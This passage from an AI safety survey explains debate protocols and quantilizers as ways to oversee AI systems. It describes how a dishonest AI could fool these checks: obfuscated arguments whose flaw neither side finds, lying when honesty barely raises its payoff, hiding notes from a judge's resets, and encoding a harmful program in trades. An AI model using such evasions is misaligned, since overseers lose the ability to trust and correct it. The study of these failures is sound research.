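Even optimal play does not always lead to the truth. Kovařík and Carey study a model in which the world is a list of features and the question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing up to N features each. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them on what she sees, but she doesn't account for the debaters choosing what to show her. A debater's score is the distance between the judge's final belief and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that belief and the debater's own answer. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth-promoting* if all its equilibria lead to the true answer.

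A debate in this model is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose two AIs debate whether all ten parts of a machine work, when each part is equally likely to work or to be broken. Each debater can reveal five features of the world. All ten parts do work, but a debater trying to show this can reveal only five of them, while its opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then puts the probability that the other five work at 1 in 32. Optimal debaters would therefore both answer about 3%, although the correct answer is 100%. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this *unfair*, because one side needs more arguments than the other.

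A debate can fail in two other ways. First, if the question is whether the number of working parts is odd or even, any unrevealed part could reverse the answer, so the judge learns nothing until she has seen them all. Second, a piece of evidence can look damning until someone reveals a further fact that explains it away. A dishonest debater can use such evidence to waste the honest debater's turns until the judge runs out of patience.

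The model is more favorable to truth when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. Optimal debaters give the same answer and present their strongest evidence, and the error depends on whether the evidence they had no time for favors one side. Debate also does well when there are known limits on how much each feature can matter, because the judge can then get close to the truth long before she has seen everything.

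Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing whether the scores depend on who speaks first. If changing the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

The scoring rule makes equilibrium play a stronger assumption than it is in a win-or-lose debate. Suppose the answer is the average of two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater can reveal two features. The features are 1 and 0, so the true answer is 0.5. If one debater answers 0.5 and reveals both features, it scores at least 0 whatever its opponent does. If it answers 0.75 and reveals only the 1, the judge's belief moves to 0.75. Against an opponent that answered 0.5, this exaggeration scores 0.25 if the opponent fails to reveal the 0, and −0.25 if the opponent reveals it. Answering 0.5 would score 0 against that opponent in either case.

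A maximin debater tells the truth here, but truth isn't a dominant strategy, because with a graded score a debater can gain more against a weak opponent by exaggerating than by being honest. An expected-value maximizer therefore exaggerates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to miss the 0.

### Judges who make mistakes

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with an unreliable judge, an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing three pixels each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search program with full access to the judge chose their moves to approximate optimal play.

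The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. Both results were well above the judge's unaided accuracy. Even with the commitment rule, though, the liar still won on about one image in nine, although the honest player knew the right answer and searched hard for the best pixels.

A human judge could find a rebuttal convincing even when the argument it attacks is true. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers this kind of judge. If every argument has such a rebuttal, the winner may just be whoever speaks last, and honesty is no longer the only equilibrium.

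The judge's errors can also multiply during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters that don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from her verdicts. The paper constructs problems on which the debaters need to give only d wrong answers before they learn the truth, if the judge is always right. If she can give k wrong verdicts, the number of wrong answers grows at least in proportion to d times k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong feedback, but in these debates it may always stay higher.

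### Flaws that neither debater can find

Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters can't find it. The challenger in the 16-number debate won because it could count primes. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this assumption too strong in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

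In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions between human debaters, with human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number. The honest debater can prove that it is not prime but doesn't know its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found nothing similar that would alert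 a judge in the physics debates.

A dishonest debater can use a general recipe from formal logic to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about 50% likely, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is wrong but not which one.

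The dishonest debater can support each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 basic claims, only one of which is false. A challenger that has to guess at every split will reach the false claim in about one debate out of 1,024. In the rest, the judge checks a true claim.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which the challenger suspects a mistake, because an honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest challenger can claim it contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the debater is honest or not, the judge sees a complicated argument, a challenger that can't identify a mistake, and a step that looks sound when she checks it.

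Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be about equally strong, so that neither could tell lies the other couldn't refute. Designers can arrange this by having a model debate a copy of itself. But equal strength doesn't help when neither debater, including the one that built the argument, knows where its flaw is.

Whether a debater is honest can depend on its decision rule. Suppose the judge accepts any argument whose checked step is sound. A debater with a flawless argument always wins, and one with the 1,024-claim lie wins 99.9% of the time. A strict maximin debater would still be honest, because one path through the lie leads to defeat. But honesty raises an expected-value maximizer's chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points, so it would lie if finding a correct argument took more effort than that gain was worth.

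Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters are limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. In the complexity analogy, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a randomized version of NP in which one party writes out a whole proof and a fast procedure checks it. Such a proof could still be too long for an unaided human to check.

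If computationally limited debaters can't carry out the winning honest strategy, they are playing a different game without that option, and its equilibria may be dishonest. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore requires a debate protocol in which honesty is the equilibrium, and separately requires that this hold for debaters with realistic computational limits. Later protocols, including doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), change the rules to try to meet the second requirement.

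## What must the debaters do for newer debate protocols to work?

Newer debate protocols try to stop a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can find. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which makes a flaw easy to find. In prover-estimator debate, the second debater only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. In the October 2026 protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the second debater picks claims at random, and the rules exclude arguments that a few false claims could overturn.

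Each protocol comes with a theorem about what a debater can achieve by playing a certain way. The theorems model human judgment as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions from the judge. The debaters can predict many of its answers from what they learned in training.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce doubly-efficient debate with the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract. Experts could review every passage, but that would cost far too much for a single piece of training feedback. Suppose a full review would take T steps, each of which is either a simple calculation or a human judgment. The debate works like the circuit debate in *Debate is efficient with your time*. The proposer writes down the result of every step, the challenger disputes one, and the judge checks only that step, consulting a person if it is a human judgment.

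If the final answer is wrong, the challenger can find a faulty step by doing the review itself and comparing results. By the theorem, an honest debater on either side needs time proportional to T log T, which is not much more than the task itself takes. The judge reads a small part of the record and needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

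Obfuscated arguments fail here because a liar can't rely on a claim that nobody can settle. But the whole argument has to exist in writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later paper on prover-estimator debate that, for a software project, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorem covers problems whose answers people could verify by going through a written record, even a very long one. The proposer may also devise its own plan, as long as it can justify the plan in the same way. The theorem doesn't cover a correct conclusion that an AI can't break down into steps people can judge.

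People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol allows for varying judgments. At each step the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters jointly draw a random number to decide whether the answer is yes. The challenger can stop the debate if it thinks a stated probability is wrong. Suppose the task is to review studies on caffeine and learning, and the proposer says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would call a certain study flawed. If the challenger objects, the judge asks many people, and the proposer wins if close to 3/4 of them call it flawed.

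This version works only if small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If no probability shifts by more than δ, the chance of a final yes must shift by less than Kδ, for some fixed K. The average of many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't, because a single error reverses it. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with T. It can still be large. With K close to 1, the constants in the proof require the judge to draw about 20 million samples to settle one objection, though a tighter proof might need far fewer.

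When judgments vary, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time instead of always. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate their result as a payoff that the debater on the correct side can guarantee in a zero-sum game, so 0.6 is a lower bound on that debater's security level. But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose a correct review would end in a yes 70% of the time, and the challenger never objects. An honest proposer then wins about 70% of debates, while one that makes up its probabilities can win them all. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes honesty more reliable against a competent challenger, but doesn't help against one that stays silent.

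The challenger matters even more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose still running the debate when people use the AI, but without human feedback. Users would trust the proposer's answer as long as the challenger pointed out no flaw. If the challenger missed a flaw or didn't report it, users would get the same signal as if the answer were sound.

### Assigning probabilities to sub-claims

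Prover-estimator debate avoids writing out the whole argument. The debaters follow a single branch of it:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into q sub-claims. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
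4. They split the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and so on for d levels, until a human judgment settles the last claim.

The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of an error, and the estimator loses the same amount. At the last level, the error is the gap between the estimate and the human judgment. At earlier levels, it is the gap between the estimate for a claim and the probability implied by the estimates for its sub-claims. The prover can also receive a small reward at the start, which is more likely if its answer agrees with the estimator's probability.

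Suppose a false claim rests on four sub-claims, all of which would have to be true. One is false, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true, which correctly implies that the main claim is false. If the prover bets that 75% is too low for one of them, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so on average it gains nothing. In the older kind of debate, where the challenger has to guess which sub-claim to attack, the same prover would win three times out of four.

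An estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on 100 sub-claims, all necessary and all true. The estimator again reports that exactly one is false, so it gives each a 99% probability of being true. The estimates imply that the main claim is false, yet the prover can't find any sub-claim where the estimator is off by more than one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *ρ-stability*. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors coincide. If the conclusion requires 100 sub-claims to all be true, ρ has to be at least 100, but for a majority vote in which two thirds of the sub-claims are true, a ρ of 4 is enough.

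An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of its authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of an error in each sub-claim, as above.

The corrected theorem has one part for each player. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim in a ρ-stable decomposition averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so when the prover finally exposes an error it gains more than it lost along the way. The other part is about dishonest provers. For every strategy the prover might use, some estimator strategy holds its average payoff to

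(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a tolerance that shrinks if the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that answers 90% of questions correctly would average at most 0.9/256 plus η.

A prover with a correct argument but no stable way to split it loses on average, so the protocol may reject true answers. Protection against false answers doesn't require stability, but it does require an estimator that plays well.

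The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over questions because of how the proof constructs the estimator. The estimator starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever the prover could gain on average from some pattern of errors, the estimator adjusts its probabilities to reduce that pattern. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can gain no more than a small amount from any remaining pattern. The estimates can still be badly wrong on particular questions, provided the prover can't tell in which direction.

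In equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, or more than 95% if ε is 1%. The rest could include the questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage. The conditions are also strict. If ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and d is 3, at most one question in 25,600 may lack a stable decomposition, and at most one in 25,600 may have sub-claims the prover can't answer.

### Why the prover has to move first

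The equilibrium in this theorem is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. The honest prover can commit to its strategy in advance because that strategy works against every estimator. The estimator's strategy in the proof depends on the prover's. It is a network of small calculations, many of which run the prover's strategy to see what it would detect. This keeps the estimator's computing needs comparable to the prover's, but a different prover may require a different estimator.

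The order of moves can matter here, unlike in von Neumann's theorem, because the prover has one fixed strategy instead of a random mix, and the estimator is fitted to that strategy. If training changes how the prover argues, an estimator that previously limited the prover's payoff may no longer do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times during training for every update to the prover.

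They also point out that nobody could carry out the construction in the proof, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find it. The size limit also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims. Splitting each claim into ten parts instead of five multiplies the limit by 65,536.

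The paper suggests that designers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to its best response, because a prover can also earn a high payoff by lying to a weak estimator.

### Picking sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, whose authors include Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the earlier theorem, replaces the estimates with random sampling. Both sides first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. A level of the debate then goes as follows:

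1. The proposer splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers have to support its position on the current claim.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

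After d levels, a person judges the claim they have reached.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of sub-claims is decisive if reversing all their answers would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and the weights in every decisive set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. When the answers are correct, it equals the smallest ρ for which the decomposition is ρ-stable.

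If the proposer's conclusion is false, its false answers form a decisive set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1, while the total weight of all sub-claims is at most ρ. The challenger picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one with a false answer.

Suppose the proposer claims that most of the 600 papers on a drug are sound and show that it works, and lists 400 that it says do. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers really support it, so at least 100 of the 400 don't. A challenger who picks one of the 400 at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false answer. If each of the 400 papers gets a weight of 1/100, every decisive set has a weight of at least 1 and the 400 papers together have a weight of 4, so ρ is 4.

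The proposer now has to defend its answer about that paper, which it may again do by splitting it into many sub-claims. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, the challenger reaches a false claim at the bottom at least

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64

of the time. A liar therefore escapes a single run with a probability of up to 63/64. To bring its chance of escape below 1%, the judge needs 293 runs with fresh random choices. Each ends in one human judgment about a final claim. If every claim split into 600 others, checking all the final claims would take 216 million.

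The burden on the debaters depends heavily on how clear the majority is. If the proposer says that a fraction f of a large set of sub-claims is true, ρ is f/(f − 1/2). The table assumes three levels with the same majority at each.

| Share claimed true | ρ | Lowest chance of catching a liar per run | Runs for a 1% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 1 in 11 | 51 |
| 67% | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
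| 60% | 6 | 1 in 216 | 993 |
| 55% | 11 | 1 in 1,331 | 6,128 |

If the proposer claimed that only 301 of the 600 papers supported its conclusion, a single false answer would overturn the majority, and the sensitivity would be 301. With a limit of 4, the proposer would lose even if it were right. It would also lose with a long mathematical proof, because every step is necessary. The paper defends this restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that combines many fuzzy judgments and fails if any one is wrong. That seems reasonable for empirical evidence. For mathematics, the prover-estimator paper suggests having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check.

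No protocol that treats human judgment as a black box could do much better. If the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of three levels, a checker that is right at least 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgments, even with an honest challenger helping. This count includes the challenger's own predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs just one judgment from a real person, but only because the challenger works through the whole argument itself.

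### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

The protocols differ in what good play achieves for each side.

| Protocol | Honest debater with the right answer | Honest opponent of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient, fixed judgments | Always wins | Always wins |
| Doubly-efficient, varying judgments | Wins at least 60% of the time | Wins at least 60% of the time |
| Prover-estimator | Averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions | Limits the prover's average payoff, with a strategy fitted to that prover |
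| Block sensitivity | Always wins | Wins at least one run in ρ^d |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is correct for a proposer with the right answer and a suitable decomposition, because honest play wins every run whatever the challenger does. Such a proposer therefore doesn't need to predict its opponent.

The theorem gives the challenger a weaker guarantee. Random sampling catches a liar at least once in 64 runs on average, whichever false claims the liar makes. This is a minimum, like a security level, and another strategy may do better against a particular opponent. If a liar always put its false claims at the top of the list, a challenger that knew this could win every run by going straight to them. Sampling is close to a dominant strategy only when the judge repeats the debate so often that sampling almost always catches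 the liar.

Even so, the challenger is in a much better position than the estimator in the older protocol. It can use the same method against every proposer, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. It only has to know how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which claims are false.

The judge still depends on the challenger to sample properly. If the challenger always picked the first sub-claim on the list, a liar could keep that one true and win every run. The goal of winning gives the challenger only a weak reason to sample, since sampling may gain it just one win in 64. However, sampling requires only a calculation and a source of random numbers, so the designers could give it to an ordinary program when the rule for combining sub-claims is explicit and the calculation is manageable. Someone would still have to check that the sub-claims relate to the main claim as the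 rule requires.

The proposer's incentive to be honest is just as small in a single run. Against a challenger that samples, an honest proposer always wins and a lying one wins up to 63/64 of the time, so the difference can be as low as 1/64, or about 1.6%. If a win is worth 1 to the proposer and lying saves it effort worth 0.02, lying is worth up to about 1.004, so a proposer that maximizes expected value would lie. If the proposer instead had to win all 293 runs to get its payoff, a lie would succeed less than 1% of the time, and saving 0.02 would no longer make lying worthwhile.

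Such a strict test can fail honest proposers, because real judges make mistakes. The theorem rules this out by treating human judgments as correct by definition. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest proposer would survive all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The designers could instead compare how often proposers lose. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims and wrongly accepted 1% of false ones, an honest proposer would lose 1% of runs and a liar would lose at least 2.5%, but telling these rates apart reliably would take more runs.

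### Checking a single AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, and that one of the AIs must be truthful. They show that a judge can do without the second AI if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments in it change. Robustness serves the same purpose as low block sensitivity. If the output is wrong, more than that fraction of the judgments the AI reports must be wrong too, so the judge can find one by checking a random sample. If the fraction is 1%, then 299 random checks will find a false report at least 95% of the time.

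The AI also has to prove that the judgments it reports lead to the output it claims, and it must not be able to change its reports to suit the judge's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents such changes by resetting the AI. The judge saves the AI's state after it has worked out its reports, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The AI answers each question without knowing the others, so it can't coordinate its lies. In a test that used an image classifier in place of human judgment, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million.

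This method catches a dishonest AI without help from an honest one, but it covers fewer problems than debate. The judge needs a complete description of the computation in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to split a claim as the debate goes on. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

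## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer limits how likely a system is to pick a bad action. It starts from a trusted *base distribution*, such as the actions people usually take in a given situation, and samples at random from the best-ranked part of it. Cut-and-choose and debate, by contrast, are meant to catch a bad plan or a false answer after an AI has produced it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to maximizing expected utility. To show the problem with maximizing, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI assigned to make money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only money, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

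### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution B, which gives each action a probability B(a), a utility function U, and a fraction q. It chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Go down the list until the base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If the last action would take the total above q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it comes to pick the best action with nonzero base probability.

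Suppose a company wants an AI to reduce its server bill, and the base distribution is over the actions its engineers would take. Savings are measured in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Saving | Base probability | Quantilizer with q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 90 | 1% | 10% |
| Change provider | 60 | 5% | 50% |
| Compress old logs | 40 | 24% | 40% |
| Switch off idle machines | 30 | 50% | 0% |
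| Do nothing | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The first two actions take up 6 of the 10 percentage points, and compressing logs takes up the other 4. On average, the engineers save 28.5 and the quantilizer saves 55. A maximizer saves 90 by deleting the backups every time.

Suppose that deleting the backups also causes an expected loss of 200, which nobody thought to include in the utility function. On average, the engineers then gain 26.5, the quantilizer gains 35, and the maximizer loses 110.

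### Why costs rise at most 1/q times

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. By construction, Q(a) is B(a)/q for actions above the cutoff, less than that for an action at the cutoff, and zero below it. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of B(a)c(a).

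The left side is the quantilizer's expected loss, and the sum on the right is the base's. The quantilizer's expected loss is at most ten times the base's when q = 10%, and at most 100 times when q = 1%. In the example, the engineers' expected loss from deleted backups is 2 and the quantilizer's is 20, which is exactly the limit for q = 10%.

The designers don't need to know the costs, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost function. This includes the square of a cost, which a designer might use to give extra weight to large losses.

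For a disaster, the cost can be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the base leads to disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent uses, the chance of at least one disaster is then at most

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%,

compared with 0.1% for the base. Over 10,000 uses, the limit rises to 63%. Designers who want to keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 uses would need a q of about 0.1.

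*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer's choice to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But this works only if disasters are rare enough in the base distribution. If the base's true rate of disaster were one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster in one of every 100 uses. It is hard to test whether the base is safe enough, because designers would need to observe about three million uses without a disaster to be 95% confident that its disaster rate is below one in a million.

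An agent that looks for a good-enough result might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get one. The bound also limits this risk. A quantilizer will build a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the people it samples from, so it will rarely do so if those people would find it bizarre. However, *Embedded Agency* expresses doubt that a quantilizer would build successors that also quantilize, a property called "tiling".

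### The designer's maximin problem

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a certain sense. Suppose the designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and average at most k under the base distribution. They want the distribution of actions S with the best guaranteed result:

max over S of (min over c of the average of U(a) − c(a) under S).

For any S, the worst cost function puts all the cost on the action a whose probability S has raised by the largest factor, t. If a has a base probability of B(a), its cost can be as high as k/B(a) without taking the base's average cost above k. The average cost under S is then kt. No cost function can make it higher, by the same argument as for the quantilizer.

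The guarantee is therefore the average utility minus kt. For a given t, the designers get the highest average utility by starting with the best action and working down, multiplying each action's probability by t until the new probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, so the best guarantee always comes from a quantilizer with some value of q.

In the server example, with k = 2, a q of 10% guarantees 55 − 20 = 35. The best q is 30%, which guarantees about 38.3, while imitating the engineers guarantees 26.5. If hidden costs could average 5, the best q would rise to 80%. If even the best guarantee is negative, the designers should leave the bill as it is.

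In this theorem the designer, not the quantilizer, plays maximin, against an imaginary opponent that sets the hidden costs. The quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and then samples. It deletes the backups one time in ten without considering what could go wrong. The minimum in the formula ranges over facts about the world that the designers don't know, so we can't use the theorem to predict how an AI would choose if left to itself.

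The guarantee depends on the agent choosing at random. An agent that always changes provider has raised the probability of that action from 5% to 100%, so its hidden harm could be 20 times the base's average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that agents that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behavior have this problem, because they can still settle on a single action. If the range of actions is continuous, each action has a base probability of zero, and the possible harm from always picking the same one is unlimited.

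### What the AI's preferences can change

The proof of the cost bound doesn't use the utility function. Changing the function changes which actions rank highest, but no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

A risk-seeker's utility might be the square of the saving. If every action has a guaranteed result, squaring the savings doesn't change the ranking, so the quantilizer behaves exactly as before. The ranking can change if some actions are gambles. Suppose that 2% of the time, engineers who would otherwise have done nothing sign a speculative contract with a 10% chance of saving 200 and a 90% chance of saving nothing.

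| Action | Average saving | Average squared saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 90 | 8,100 |
| Speculative contract | 20 | 4,000 |
| Change provider | 60 | 3,600 |
| Compress old logs | 40 | 1,600 |
| Switch off idle machines | 30 | 900 |

With q = 10%, a quantilizer that ranks by average saving never signs the contract, while one that ranks by squared saving signs it 20% of the time. Favoring risk can therefore raise the expected cost of such contracts from zero to ten times what it is for the engineers, but no utility function can raise it above that.

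The same is true of a hostile ranking. If an AI wanted the disaster in the earlier example and ranked it first, the disaster would still happen only one time in 10,000. Designers could therefore let an AI they don't trust do the ranking, as long as an ordinary program does the sampling and the AI has no other way to affect the world. The bound doesn't cover anything the AI might do while ranking the actions.

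The bound depends on the system sampling as specified. If an expected-value maximizer made the final choice, it would pick the top action every time, because sampling can only lower its average utility. The designers therefore need to control the sampling themselves or have evidence that the AI does it faithfully.

Each action's cost must also stay the same whether the base or the quantilizer picks it. Suppose the cheap provider copes well when 5% of companies switch to it. If every company used this quantilizer, half of them would switch, and the provider might fail. The cost of switching would then be higher than it ever was for the engineers, and the bound wouldn't cover the increase. The same problem arises when other agents respond to the quantilizer's policy.

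### When hidden effects can be good

Carey drops the assumption, used so far, that hidden effects can only make an action worse than it looks. The true value of an action is U(a) + I(a), where I is a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The only condition on I is that it averages at least −k under human demonstrations. The best strategy depends on how large hidden gains and losses can be.

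| Hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Gains limited, losses unlimited | Quantilize |
| Losses limited, gains unlimited | Maximize or imitate |
| Both unlimited | Imitate |

A quantilizer's guarantee is weaker if human behavior can have even limited benefits that the utility function omits, because the quantilizer can discard the actions that bring them. If these hidden gains can be as large as g, the guarantee falls by g(1 − q)/q, which is 9g when q = 10%.

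If neither gains nor losses have a limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee. Suppose people take each of two actions half the time, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden loss of 1,000. The hidden effects average out to zero. But a quantilizer with q = 1/2 whose utility function slightly favors the second action will choose it every time and lose 1,000. Taylor identified the same weakness. According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility.

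When losses have a limit but gains don't, the choice depends on that limit. In the server example, the maximizer would be guaranteed at least 80 if no hidden loss could exceed 10. If hidden losses could reach 200, it would be guaranteed only −110, and imitating the engineers would be safer.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed reward. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximize that reward leaned and fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts.

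The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The theory gave quantilizers an advantage only in pinball, because it was the one task where hidden effects could only be bad. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated quantilizers, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them.

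### Sequences of decisions

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because quantilizing each decision separately is different from quantilizing a whole plan.

Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 twice, all numbers are equally likely under the base distribution, and higher numbers are better. If it quantilizes each choice with q = 1/8, both numbers will be above 7/8. Such pairs come up one time in 64 under the base distribution, so quantilizing each choice makes them 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair as a single choice, it samples from pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely. Over n decisions, quantilizing each one separately can make a sequence of choices (1/q)^n times as likely, while quantilizing the whole plan makes it at most 1/q times as likely.

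The difference may not matter if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, because the total obeys the bound if each part does. But some harms arise only from a combination of decisions. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. With q = 1/2, each choice can become twice as likely, so the AI can freely choose whether to buy or sell. If another computer records every trade as a 0 or a 1 and runs the result as a program after a million trades, the AI could write any program it liked. If it quantilized the whole sequence of trades instead, it could at most double the tiny chance that coin tosses would produce a particular harmful program.

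LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, lists an extension to sequences that Vanessa Kosoy published in 2018. Kosoy's model has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Hidden costs depend on which states the agent visits. The relevant ratio is then the share of time the agent spends in a state, divided by the share a trusted reference policy spends there, with later steps counting for less. The best policy maximizes

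average reward − η × (largest such ratio),

where η reflects how large the hidden costs may be. This is again a maximin solution for the designer, but in general it no longer amounts to sampling from the top fraction of a list. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the policy in polynomial time, and that the policy needs to take into account only the current state if the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor.

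The model can handle the trading example only if each state includes the full record of trades so far. The damage from running a harmful program can then be assigned to a particular state. But a million trades can produce 2^1,000,000 different records, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be too slow to use.

An earlier approach, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), deals with states in which the agent observes a false reward. In the simplest version, the agent can stay in any state. It finds the states whose observed reward is above a threshold and picks one at random. If few states are corrupt, its average loss is close to zero. Picking at random helps because false rewards tend to be in the states that a maximizer would seek out. The paper notes that picking at random would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were randomly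 placed.

### Sampling from language models

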